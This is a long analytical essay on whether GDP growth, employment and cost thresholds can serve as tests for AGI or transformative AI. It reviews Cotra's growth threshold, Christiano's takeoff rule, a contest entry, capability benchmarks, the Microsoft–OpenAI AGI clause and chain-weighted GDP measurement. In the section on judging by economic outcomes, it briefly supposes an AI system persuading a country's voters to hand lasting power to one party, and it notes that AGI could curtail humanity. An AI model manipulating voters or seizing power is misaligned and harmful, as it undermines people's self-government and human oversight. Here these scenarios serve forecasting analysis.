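# Can economic indicators alone measure the impact of advanced AI?

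## Economic growth and employment as tests of advanced AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do nearly all the tasks that humans do. Researchers disagree over which tasks count, what the work may cost, and whether the system must be in use or merely exist. Transformative AI (TAI) is AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Neither term has an agreed test. People who forecast when such systems will arrive need one so that their predictions can be checked, and many have taken theirs from economics. They count AI as general or transformative once world output grows at a stated rate or machines take over a stated share of paid work. Forecasts that rely on such figures alone may miss changes in how people live, what they value and which states hold power.

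### Output, growth and participation

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a period, usually a quarter or a year. It doesn't separately count goods that firms use up in making something else, such as the flour in a loaf of bread. Gross world product (GWP) is the sum of all countries' GDP, converted to a common currency. Market exchange rates give poorer countries a smaller share of the total than rates that adjust for their lower prices. Since many poorer countries have grown quickly in recent decades, using price-adjusted rates tends to show faster world growth.

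A growth threshold for advanced AI makes sense only in real terms, because inflation alone could otherwise satisfy it. Real growth is the increase in a country's output after statisticians remove the effect of price changes. If spending on output rises 5% in a year when prices rise 2%, real growth is a little under 3%. Statistical offices commonly calculate growth period by period and weight each good's growth by its current share of spending, a method called chain weighting.

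Growth compounds, so the time an economy takes to double is often easier to grasp than the annual rate. At a constant annual rate *g*, output doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years, which is about 70 years at 1% growth and about 23 years at 3%.

The broadest common measure of employment is the labour force participation rate, the share of adults working or looking for work. The unemployment rate covers only people in the labour force. In a town of 100 adults where 60 are working and 4 are looking for work, participation is 64% and unemployment is about 6%. If those four stop looking, unemployment falls to zero and participation falls to 60%. Displacement of workers by machines is therefore better tracked with both figures. Neither shows people moving between industries, which some of the tests below depend on.

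### From the Industrial Revolution to a rate of growth

The comparison with the Industrial Revolution came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, which was then deciding how much to spend on the risks of AI. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defined transformative AI as AI that sets off a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky acknowledged that this left a great deal to judgment, so he added a more detailed definition that AI could meet in several ways. First, AI systems could do, unaided, everything human scientists do in developing a technology that then drives such a transition. Second, they could perform, unaided and at about the cost of employing people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or earned over half of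 total world wages. Third, surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology built around AI could become the main driver of a change on that scale.

Only Karnofsky's test of jobs and wages is directly economic, and even that one concerns what AI could do at a given price, so it can be met without anyone losing a job. Its list of tasks is fixed as of 2016, so occupations that appear later do not affect the threshold. The test accepts either most jobs or most wages, which are different thresholds. A machine that did the work of poorly paid farm labourers everywhere might come close to a majority of jobs but account for a small part of the wage bill, while one that did the work of well-paid professionals might do the reverse. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists an earlier definition with a similar threshold, which requires AI to replace humans in at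 least 50% of economically useful work.

Many readers took "transformative" to mean something smaller than Open Philanthropy intended, partly because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" was already common. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser tried to correct this by charting six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. On those charts, the change that followed the Industrial Revolution was far larger than the changes caused by the Black Death and both world wars. Open Philanthropy therefore illustrated the term with several measures of how people fared, rather than with economic growth alone.

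Ajeya Cotra, a colleague at Open Philanthropy, expressed the threshold as a rate of economic growth. Her 2020 draft report on AI timelines defines transformative AI as software with at least as profound an impact on the world's trajectory as the Industrial Revolution had. The forecaster nostramus quotes the passage in the background to a question on the forecasting site Metaculus. Cotra reasons that gross world product (GWP) grew at roughly 0.1% a year before 1700 and roughly 1% a year after 1850, a tenfold acceleration. GWP now grows at 2–3% a year, so another tenfold acceleration would mean growth of 20–30% a year, enough to more than double the world economy within four years.

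The analogy preserves only the ratio. The historical acceleration took about 150 years and added less than one percentage point to annual growth, whereas Cotra's would add about 18 to 27 points. Someone who thinks the Industrial Revolution mattered because of how it changed cities, families or armies could accept the comparison and still see no reason why a repeat should need 20% growth. Cotra offered the figure as a rough analogy. When she introduced the idea in an interview the following year, on AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she first described it more broadly, as having as much impact on the world as the industrial or the agricultural revolution.

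Her definition also requires that the software cause the acceleration *assuming that people use it everywhere it would be profitable to use it*, a condition that later users often dropped. If a government finished such a program and locked it away, GWP would keep growing at 3%, but the program would still be transformative on Cotra's wording, because the test concerns what would happen under full use. The drawback is that no statistical office publishes what growth would be under full use.

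Open Philanthropy itself lost the condition in a later report, on whether "explosive growth" of more than 30% a year is plausible by 2100. There the definition has become AI that drives GWP to grow at about 20–30% a year. The report goes on to reason that strong grounds for expecting 3% growth until 2100 would rule out transformative AI this century. This follows if the definition refers to growth that actually occurs. It does not follow from Cotra's own wording, since an economy growing at 3% might contain transformative software that law, cost of adoption or plain caution kept out of use. (The report found no such strong grounds, so its conclusion survives the slip.)

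The same report gives the theory behind the growth test. For most of history, according to this theory, more ideas meant more output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas, so growth sped up. This loop broke around 1880 because richer families began to have fewer children. Since 1900, GDP per head in the leading economies has grown at a steady 2% or so a year. AI that could replace human workers and researchers would restore the loop, because extra output could fund more AI systems, although it no longer leads to more people. Economists have not generally expected this. In the survey the report relies on, experts forecast on average that output per head would grow by 2.1% a year up to 2100, and all of them thought it 90% likely that the rate would stay below 5%. However, the survey did not prompt them to think about advanced AI, and they rated their own expertise on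 the subject at 6 out of 10.

Metaculus needed an event that a moderator could judge to have happened or not. The question by nostramus uses 25% annual growth in GWP, near the middle of Cotra's range, and presents economic impact as a more concrete way of classifying AI than the ability to learn what humans can learn. Economic impact is certainly easier to verify. But Cotra's growth is hypothetical, while the question requires recorded growth, so forecasters have to predict how fast firms will adopt the technology and whether governments will let them, as well as when it will exist.

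Researchers came to use economic growth to measure the speed of AI takeoff as well as the arrival of advanced AI. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from modest to overwhelming capability or impact, and researchers have long argued over whether it will be slow or fast. According to Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed using gross world product (GWP) to settle the question. Under this proposal, takeoff is slow if GWP doubles over some four-year period before the start of the first one-year period in which it doubles.

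If growth in four successive years is 5%, 15%, 25% and 40%, output slightly more than doubles (1.05 × 1.15 × 1.25 × 1.40 ≈ 2.11). If output then doubles again in the fifth year alone, takeoff is slow under the rule. If growth in the first four years is instead 3%, 4%, 10% and 30%, output rises by only about half, so a doubling in the fifth year would make takeoff fast. Even a slow takeoff would involve rapid growth, since a four-year doubling requires an average of about 19% a year, just below the bottom of Cotra's range for transformative AI. Kokotajlo quotes Christiano as saying that he thinks of slow takeoff as like the Industrial Revolution but ten to a hundred times faster.

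Kokotajlo thought Cotra's wording had by then become the standard definition of transformative AI, and he noticed people drawing conclusions from it. Some argued that transformative AI must be very unlikely because growth in gross world product had stopped accelerating over the past century. Others told him that anyone who gave even odds to transformative AI by 2032 should give nearly even odds to 8% growth by 2025, because progress is usually continuous. He also calculated a date from a model by David Roodman that fits a curve to thousands of years of output data. In the median case, the curve reaches infinity in 2047, from which Kokotajlo calculated that transformative AI would arrive in 2037. He did not endorse any of these conclusions, because he thought the decisive events could come years before growth accelerates.

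### Tests of cost

Other economic definitions of advanced AI are based on prices rather than output. In a report for Open Philanthropy on when AGI might arrive, Tom Davidson defined AGI as software, whether one program or several, that can match any person at practically all mental work for no more than it would cost to pay someone to do it. A system that matched a lawyer's work at fifty times the lawyer's fee would therefore fail the test. But a system could meet this definition in a single laboratory without affecting any country's national accounts.

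Open Philanthropy used a similar standard in 2023, when it offered $225,000 in prizes for essays that might change its views on AI. One of the contest's two questions was the probability of AGI by 1 January 2043 (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023, *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). Open Philanthropy defined AGI roughly as AI that people could quickly and cheaply train to do almost everything of economic or strategic value, at about the cost of human labor or less. The word "strategic" extends the definition to work that matters to governments and armies, whether or not anyone sells it.

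Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) made this standard stricter and more exact, and put the chance of meeting it in time below 1%. They set the price at $25 an hour for most human work and counted only AI deployed at scale by the deadline. A brilliant system that cost too much to run would not pass, nor would a cheap one with large gaps in its abilities. They required deployment because the contest's organisers were worried about danger to humanity, and AI cannot become dangerous by doing ordinary work in enormous quantity unless it is deployed.

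A fixed price has the advantage over "human cost" that it does not change if competition from AI pushes wages down. Under a human-cost test, a system that undercut workers last year may not undercut them this year, even though the system is the same. The disadvantage of a fixed price is that it ignores wage differences between places. A machine that costs $20 an hour is cheaper than a worker in Zurich but far more expensive than a worker elsewhere who earns $2 an hour. A single world price can therefore classify a system as cheaper than people even when most of the people it would compete with are cheaper than the system.

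One of the narrower economic tests uses a single firm's profit. Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI Hype* mentions that Microsoft set $100 billion in profit as one of its thresholds for advanced AI. That is about a thousandth of annual world output, and a company could reach it by selling a very popular product that clearly isn't general intelligence.

### The 2023 contest entry

One of the 135 submissions to the contest (Schukraft, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, 2023) combines most of these tests and gives a reason for using only economic ones. It discusses the odds of AGI by 2043 and appeared on 14 March 2023 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who work on AI risk. The index page, EA Forum's *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (2023), lists its author only as srhoades10.

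The author does not use a purely economic definition. Part of it concerns capability: one or more programs must be able to do almost any human task at a cost competitive with a livable wage in a developed country. They must also be able to run businesses or carry out innovative, highly skilled work such as scientific research. A single system may do all this, or a collection of narrow ones, as long as the narrow ones can handle work that calls for strategy and decisions. The rest of the definition concerns outcomes, and here srhoades10 would accept any of the following:

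- GWP growth rises to about 6% a year and stays there.
- GWP growth falls to 0% or below and stays there.
- Labour in one or more large sectors, services included, falls by 40% or more.

The 6% figure is based on a claim that GWP has grown by an average of 4% a year since 1900, which would make 6% an increase of half. That baseline looks too high. Cotra put current growth at 2–3%, and the long historical series in the Open Philanthropy report on explosive growth shows the rate rising from 0.3% to 3% over a few hundred years. Output would have grown about 124-fold between 1900 and 2023 at 4% a year, compared with about 38-fold at 3%. World population rose roughly fivefold over those years, so 4% growth would mean that output per head rose about 25-fold. At the 2% a year that the report gives for the leading economies, output per head would have risen only about 11-fold. The 4% claim therefore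 implies that output per head grew by more than twice as large a factor worldwide as in the richest countries, which the report's figures don't support.

With a 3% baseline, the growth rate would have to double to reach the threshold, which makes the test harder than srhoades10 presents it. It is still far easier than the other growth tests, as the doubling times show.

| Real growth per year | Where the figure comes from | Time to double | Output after ten years (start = 1) |
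|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Roughly the present rate | 23 years | 1.3 |
| 6% | The contest entry | 12 years | 1.8 |
| 19% | Christiano's four-year doubling | 4 years | 5.7 |
| 20% | Bottom of Cotra's range | 3.8 years | 6.2 |
| 25% | The Metaculus question | 3 years | 9.3 |
| 30% | Top of Cotra's range | 2.6 years | 13.8 |
| 100% | Christiano's one-year doubling | 1 year | 1,024 |

The threshold was meant to be close to the Industrial Revolution. By the entry's own numbers, however, the Industrial Revolution raised growth eightfold, from 0.5% to 4%, while AGI would need to multiply it by only one and a half. Instead, srhoades10 compares the rise with a quadrupling of growth between 1800 and 1900, and adds that the world has come near 6% several times in the past 75 years. That history makes the threshold more believable as a forecast but weaker as a sign of AGI, because growth of nearly 6% has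 happened without AGI. The test therefore depends on how long the growth lasts, which the entry leaves vague. It requires durable growth, outside depressions and the temporary surges around them, but gives no number of years. A forecaster using the test would have to choose one, and the choice between three years and ten could easily decide whether the event occurs by 2043.

The test of zero growth is more unusual. srhoades10 includes it because rising output might fail to capture what AGI does. AGI might drastically curtail humanity or end it, which would hardly show up as a boom. srhoades10 leaves those outcomes out of the estimate itself, judging their probability by 2043 negligible compared with that of wars or a severe decline in living conditions from other causes. Lasting economic stagnation or decline still counts. But economies can also stagnate without AI. The report on explosive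 growth describes stagnation as highly plausible this century because population growth is slowing, so the number of researchers will grow more slowly while new ideas become harder to find. The entry's definition does not distinguish that kind of stagnation from one caused by AI.

srhoades10 bases the labour threshold, a 40% fall in a large sector, on the decline of farming, which employed more than half the workforce of the leading nations around 1750 and less than 5% by 2000. It is unclear whether the threshold means 40% of the sector's own workers or 40 percentage points of the whole workforce. A sector that shrinks from 30% to 18% of the workforce would meet the first threshold, but it could not meet the second even if it disappeared. A sector can also lose most of its workers while labour force participation barely changes, as happened when most displaced farm workers moved into factories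 and then into services. Karnofsky's wage test would detect a machine able to do the farm work, while the sectoral test would detect workers leaving farming for any reason.

The entry limits its list of outcomes to economic indicators because culture, quality of life and geopolitics have fewer agreed and accessible quantitative measures than output and employment do. The author grants that AGI would surely affect those other domains too. This argument concerns what forecasters can check, and it gives no reason to think that a change in who governs, or in how people live, would matter less than a three-point change in the growth of world output.

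## The case for judging by economic outcomes alone

The contest entry's reason for using only economic indicators, the lack of agreed measures elsewhere, is part of a longer argument with four premises:

1. A forecast needs an outcome that anyone can check.
2. Output and employment figures provide one.
3. Culture, quality of life and geopolitics have no comparable measures.
4. Any large effect of AI in those domains will come with a large economic effect, or after one.

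If all four hold, forecasters can judge advanced AI by economic figures alone and miss nothing important.

Economic outcomes alone are a reliable test only if output always changes a lot by the time politics or culture does. People who make the argument usually leave out this claim, but the conclusion fails without it. Suppose an AI system persuades most of a country's voters to hand lasting power to one party, while output grows at 3% throughout. Forecasters would still need something to check, GDP would still be the easiest thing to check, and people would still disagree about how to measure political freedom, but a growth test would miss the change. A slight rise in growth beforehand would not help a forecaster whose threshold is 20%.

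### Support for the premises

The need for a checkable outcome is the easiest premise to defend. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) examines the claim that AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult at many mental tasks. It judges the claim by five families of definitions, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held only under the definitions based on task performance. It failed under three other families, and the result under the economic family was inconclusive because evidence of machines replacing labour was missing. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the details deserve little weight. But the example shows how two forecasters could watch the same system, disagree about whether AGI had arrived, and both claim to have been right.

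Output has several advantages as a measure. Economists have estimated it far into the past, so Cotra could compare growth before 1700 with growth after 1850, though the early figures are reconstructions. It also combines millions of different tasks in one number. Statisticians can use prices to add up goods as different as a loaf of bread and a legal contract, without deciding for themselves which matters more. Finally, AI developers would find it hard to game. A company can train a model on the questions in a test, but to raise world output by ten percentage points it has to sell something that many people find useful. Governments have reasons to exaggerate growth, but they aren't usually the ones claiming that AGI has arrived.

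The claim that other areas lack measures comparable to economic ones also has some support from AI researchers. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report on what might follow AGI, calls social and cultural progress very important but treats measuring it as far beyond the report's scope. Its reason is that technology can advance against natural limits, whereas societies move through actions and reactions that settle into temporary balances. Economic output can increase, but it isn't clear what "more culture" would mean. This is a good reason to doubt that a single index could ever measure culture the way GDP measures production. It is a weaker reason to give up on narrower measures, and it hardly applies to parts of the quality of life such as how long people live.

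The best evidence for the premise about timing is that well-being and economic output tend to rise together. People in richer countries generally live longer, lose fewer children and spend more years at school. The measures of well-being on Muehlhauser's charts changed enormously in the same era as output. The premise also has a plausible mechanism, since AI can't change many lives unless many people use it, and widespread use requires data centres, electricity and paid subscriptions, all of which enter GDP.

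However, a correlation across countries doesn't show which came first. Countries with twice the income tend to have better health, but the correlation would look much the same if health improved ten years before income or ten years after. The mechanism also doesn't require a large economic effect, since a government could use AI to watch every citizen for a small fraction of GDP. Kokotajlo argues that power can shift before growth does, which directly challenges this premise.

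### False positives, false negatives and timeliness

An economic criterion is a proxy, a measured quantity that stands in for the one that matters. It gives a false positive when it is met without the event it stands for, as when a recovery from war pushes growth above 6%, and a false negative when the event happens but the criterion is not met. A criterion can also be right but late. If a growth figure confirms in 2040 what happened in 2035, it can be used to score a forecast but comes too late to help anyone prepare.

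Both kinds of error change the forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving by a certain date, and uses a low growth threshold that the world would cross in 90% of futures with such AI and 10% of futures without it. The chance of crossing the threshold is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26%. If the forecaster keeps the same view of AI but uses a much higher threshold, the two figures might be 50% and 1%, and the chance of crossing it falls to 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.01, or about 11%.

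The premise about timing, if true, would solve the problems of false negatives and delay, but not false positives, because rapid growth could still have a cause other than AI. Raising the threshold makes false positives less likely, but at 20% or 30% growth the premise becomes much harder to believe, since it then requires that nothing else of great importance happen before the economy is doubling every three or four years.

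Which error is worse depends on how the definition is used. Aguilera Briones points out that a definition meant to trigger protective measures should do so early, so it can reasonably tolerate false positives. A definition used for forecasting benefits from being tied to a measurable trend. One that decides a contract or a legal duty can tolerate fewer false alarms than one that serves as a warning. The Open Philanthropy contest was concerned with both forecasting and danger, so it is hard to say that ease of checking should decide which definition to use.

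### Capability tests

The main alternative is to test what AI can do, regardless of its effect on the world. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind grade systems by their performance and the range of tasks they cover. As *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises the grades, an "Emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person, and a "Competent" one matches the median skilled adult on most tasks. "Expert" and "Virtuoso" systems reach the 90th and 99th percentiles, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that the tasks must have real-world value, which can be social or artistic as well as economic. The scheme therefore counts some abilities that an economic test would miss unless somebody paid for them.

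Real systems are harder to grade than the scheme's percentiles suggest. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* reports that the scheme rates systems from about 2024 as "Emerging AGI". *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that it rates current systems as "Competent" narrow AI and not as AGI at any level. If researchers can't agree on how the scheme rates existing systems, it would be a poor way to settle a bet.

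*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the mental range and skill of a well-educated adult, and scores models against that definition. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists based on more than a century of research on human test results. The list has ten broad abilities, including reasoning, mathematics, vision and memory, each worth up to 10% of the total score. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. The paper describes what to test instead of setting fixed questions, so evaluators can replace questions that a model has already seen.

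The total depends heavily on how one combines the scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every area, and compares models under several kinds of average. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would turn GPT-5's 57% into 0% because of the single zero for memory. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their score measures human-level AI, not "economy-level" AI, and doesn't directly predict automation. A system could score 100% and still lack the specialised knowledge an employer would pay for.

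Individual benchmarks, fixed sets of problems with known scoring rules, are easier to check than either scheme, but their recent history is the best argument for economic criteria. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI, was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026, and Epoch then declared the tier saturated. The two scores come from different versions of the tier. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a correction in June that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and left 43 problems in the top tier.

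The best scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve completely, rose from near zero to near perfect in about six months. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the test's March launch, gave the best leading model 0.5%. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported two scores for that newer model on the same day in September, 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing context. The foundation did not claim that the model was AGI. A forecaster who had chosen a near-perfect score as the test for AGI would have had to decide which software counted, and choosing the second would have produced a false positive by the foundation's own account.

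SWE-bench Verified, which measures how well models fix faults in real software, failed in another way. OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark in February 2026, which The Decoder covered in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. Of the 138 often-failed problems it examined, at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct answers. A model's score could therefore be too high because it remembered the problems, or too low because the tests were wrong.

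World output is free of these faults, since it has no maximum score and nobody can memorise it. But capability tests can give results much sooner, because researchers can test a model before its release, whereas a year of rapid growth takes at least a year to observe. They also apply to a system that its owner never sells. Capability tests are therefore better at detecting advances that economic tests would miss or detect late, while economic tests are better at avoiding the false positives that come from training a model for the test. Google DeepMind was still working on better capability tests in 2026, when *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* blamed a lack of empirical grounding for the tendency to both overhype and underestimate AI.

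### Companies that put AGI in money terms

Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, would rather skip capability milestones altogether. In Patel's *Satya Nadella*, a podcast interview from February 2025, he called it "nonsensical benchmark hacking" for companies like his to announce that they had reached AGI. For him the real benchmark was the world economy growing at 10%. He also mentioned 7%, and 5% after inflation for the developed world, so he seems to have meant a general order of growth more than an exact threshold. (He said too that the developed world's growth of about 2% comes to nothing after inflation, but growth figures of that kind are normally adjusted for inflation already.)

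Patel replied that 10% growth in a $100 trillion economy would mean an extra $10 trillion a year, and asked why, in that case, Microsoft was spending only $80 billion. Nadella answered that supply has to match demand, and that he watches the revenue from running models to see whether customers are getting real value. His benchmark is demanding, and Microsoft can't simply declare that it has been met. The history of Microsoft's own contract with OpenAI shows why that is an advantage.

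Under that contract, Microsoft stood to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. The original 2019 agreement became public in a 2026 court case. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) gives the agreement's definition as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". This is almost word for word the definition in OpenAI's 2018 charter, as Willison (2026) records in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. The definition doesn't specify which work counts or who decides whether AI does it better.

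A later agreement, from 2023, added a profit threshold. According to a report by the news site The Information, which Willison quotes and which drew on documents OpenAI had given to investors, AGI would arrive only when OpenAI had systems with the *ability* to generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* adds that OpenAI did not expect an annual profit until 2029. The threshold was therefore a cumulative sum set by the terms of OpenAI's financing. Microsoft alone had hoped for a $92 billion return on its early investments, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). If OpenAI had promised its investors half as much, the threshold for AGI would have been half as high, even if the systems' capabilities were the same.

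Even with a dollar figure, no one could check the test, because a company's accounts show its profits but not the ability to generate them. In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any claim to have reached AGI (OpenAI, 2025). Until then, OpenAI alone could decide when it had done so, and Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft was worried about a premature declaration. The companies dropped the clause in April 2026, and the payments that OpenAI still owes Microsoft are now "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). A person familiar with Microsoft's position told the Financial Times that Microsoft had given up exclusivity "in return for certainty" (carried in The Irish Times as *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal*, 2026).

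The two companies had good lawyers and strong reasons to want a precise definition, but they ended up without one. Part of the problem was that only OpenAI could make the declaration, and it stood to gain from doing so. National growth figures largely avoid this conflict of interest, but only because statisticians measure what has been produced. The contract refers to "ability", which forecasters also care about and growth figures don't measure.

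### Potential and realised impact

Law and habit can keep capable AI out of use and so hold growth down. Nadella wants to judge AI by growth, but he too expects growth to lag behind what AI can do. He told Patel that the real issue in deploying AI would be changing how organisations work. His example was how a multinational company made forecasts before PCs, email and spreadsheets. Faxes went round, somebody turned them into a memo, and people filled in numbers. A company that bought spreadsheets but kept the faxes would have gained very little.

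The short forum post *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* considers the case in which governments keep AI out of housing and medicine. It argues that people still need a term for a world with very strong AI tools that aren't making everybody rich. It also questions whether the forces keeping AI out of housing would keep it out of AI safety research. If they wouldn't, AI could transform a few lightly regulated fields while the heavily regulated ones held down total GDP. The post suggests looking for other figures and asks which ones would have shown computers replacing typists.

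Low growth is still some evidence of how strong AI is. The more AI could earn, the more money firms and governments lose by leaving it idle, and the harder they will push to remove obstacles to using it. Patel calculates that 10% growth would be worth $10 trillion a year, and it is hard to imagine every country turning that down for decades. Thirty years of 3% growth after the release of a supposedly transformative system would be strong evidence that the system was weaker or more expensive than people thought, though three years would be very weak evidence.

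Cotra's definition gets round the problem of idle AI by assuming that people use the software wherever it would be profitable. But weak AI and unused AI can produce the same statistics. As a rough illustration, suppose that growth without AI is 3% and that observed growth rises in proportion to adoption:

*g* = 3% + *a*(*G* − 3%)

Here *g* is the growth that statisticians observe, *G* is growth under full use, and *a* is the share of profitable uses that people have taken up. Observed growth is 5.2% if *G* is 25% and *a* is one tenth, but also if *G* is only 5.2% and people use the AI wherever it is profitable. The software meets Cotra's definition of transformative in the first case but falls far short of it in the second. To tell the two cases apart, a forecaster has to estimate *a* separately by working out what the AI can do and what it would cost in each line of work, and the economic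 criterion was supposed to make those capability questions unnecessary.

Aguilera Briones finds the same weakness in a threshold that forecasters and risk researchers often use, the automation of more than 90% of the economic roles of 2025. The threshold depends on whether automation is feasible, not whether it has been adopted, and feasibility is hard to settle until somebody deploys the system. Forecasts of feasibility also vary with the wording of the question. In an expert survey that the paper cites, the median date was 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people but 2116 for full automation of labour, though both questions concerned what machines could do.

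Cotra's clause also leaves it unclear whether "profitable" means profitable under existing law. If it does, and a hospital would pay a ruinous fine for letting AI operate on patients, then AI surgery isn't profitable there, and an estimate of growth under full use would exclude it. The clause would then correct for slow habits but not for prohibitions, so it would address only half of the problem. If "profitable" ignores legal barriers, the clause corrects for both, but forecasters would have to estimate growth under laws that no country has passed.

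## How real GDP growth can slow while production speeds up

Even if firms used AI everywhere it was profitable, measured growth might not rise by much. Real growth is an average over all the goods an economy makes, and goods that become very cheap can count for very little in that average. Philip Trammell, a researcher at Epoch AI, argues that technology could advance many times faster than it does now while real GDP grew at about the same rate, or even more slowly. A test based on growth would then give a false negative, even if no law or habit held the technology back.

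### What the average measures

Real growth over a short period is the sum of each good's growth in quantity multiplied by its share of spending:

*g* = *s*₁*g*₁ + *s*₂*g*₂ + … + *s*ₙ*g*ₙ

Suppose people spend 10% of their money on electronics and 90% on everything else. If output of electronics rises 50% in a year and output of everything else rises 1%, real growth is 0.10 × 50% + 0.90 × 1% = 5.9%. If electronics later become so cheap that they make up only 1% of spending, the same increases in output give real growth of about 1.5%.

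Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, sets out when this average tracks how well off people are. Everyone must have the same preferences, and the share of a budget that goes to each good must not change with income. Economists call preferences homothetic if they meet the condition about income. A person with such preferences who becomes twice as rich buys twice as much of everything. It is then possible to rank that person's purchases with a score *U* that doubles whenever every quantity doubles. (The score only ranks purchases, so doubling it needn't mean twice as much happiness.)

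Shoppers buy each good until its price is in proportion to what one more unit would add to *U*. The good's share of spending is then

*s*ᵢ = *U*ᵢ*x*ᵢ / *U*

where *x*ᵢ is the quantity and *U*ᵢ is what one more unit adds to the score. A theorem of Euler's guarantees that the terms *U*ᵢ*x*ᵢ add up to *U*. With these shares in the growth formula, real growth is exactly the growth rate of *U*. Higher real output always means a higher score, and it makes no difference which good became plentiful first, because *U* depends only on what people have now.

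No real population meets these conditions. Someone close to starvation spends almost everything on food, while a billionaire spends a tiny fraction of income on it. When the share of income people spend on each good changes with their income, real GDP has no necessary connection with well-being, and its level can depend on the order in which changes happened. Perfect data on every price and quantity would not fix this. Trammell distinguishes this problem from gaps in the data, such as free services and home cooking, which better surveys could in principle fill.

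### Old prices and current prices

Valuing every year's output at a single year's prices seems to solve this, because a good then keeps its weight as it gets cheaper. But in *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?*, Wentworth (2021) shows that measured growth then depends heavily on which year is chosen. His imaginary economy makes three units each of apples and brass, at $1 a unit. A new technique cuts the price of brass to 10 cents, and brass output rises to 15 units while apple output stays the same. Total output triples from $6 to $18 at the old prices, but rises only 36%, from $3.30 to $4.50, at the new ones.

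American statisticians now use both sets of prices. In 1996, the US Department of Commerce switched to an index pioneered by the economist Irving Fisher (Whelan, 2000, *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data*). The index takes the geometric mean of the two growth factors, which for apples and brass is √(3 × 1.36), or about 2. Statisticians repeat the calculation for each pair of neighbouring periods and multiply the results together, which is called chaining.

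Computers were a large part of the reason for the change. Their prices had fallen so far, Steindel explains in *Chain-weighting*, that the old method, with its fixed base year, was overstating growth. Buyers move towards goods that have become cheaper, and old prices give those goods too much weight. The department's Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) warned that fixed weights overstate growth after the base year and understate it before. However, the San Francisco Fed's *Using Chain-Weighted NIPA Data* points out that under chaining, real consumption, investment, government purchases and net exports no longer generally add up to real GDP.

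Wentworth concludes that real GDP mainly tracks the goods that technology has changed least. He estimates that the cost of a transistor has fallen by a factor of a trillion since 1960, while US real GDP has risen about sixfold. After a huge jump in AI, statisticians would value output at the new prices, and the expensive goods would be those AI hadn't made cheaper, such as old master paintings. He thinks smooth growth in the past is almost no evidence about whether AI will arrive smoothly.

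This claim is too strong for chained figures. Wentworth mentions chaining only in a disclaimer, although the sixfold figure is chained. Chaining weights a good by its share of spending while its output is growing. Wentworth concedes that a boom in one sector can produce good growth for a few years before falling prices reduce the sector's weight. An AI boom could therefore appear in the growth figures as it happened, if people were spending a lot on what AI produced.

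Commenters on Wentworth's post also defend the low weight on cheap goods. Wine made in 2058 can't be bought today at any price, and in 2058 it will presumably be quite affordable. Judged by price alone, that would be an infinite improvement in technology, but nobody would expect it to transform the world. Over short periods, real growth weights each increase by what buyers would pay for a little more of the good, which sensibly distinguishes the wine from a medicine that people badly need. This works poorly for large changes over long periods, when the value of a little more is a poor guide to the value of the whole amount.

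Returning to fixed prices would not help, because a forecaster who used them would get false positives whenever any one good became abundant. Trammell imagines the ocean turning into orange juice. Measured at the old price of juice, output would explode, but people would live much as before. Jess Riedel, replying to an earlier post by Trammell, makes the same point with transistors, which cost about $1,000 each in 1949. The world now makes nearly 10²¹ of them a year. At 1949 prices, a single year's production would be worth about $10²⁴, or ten billion times the present output of the world economy.

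### Two goods and full automation

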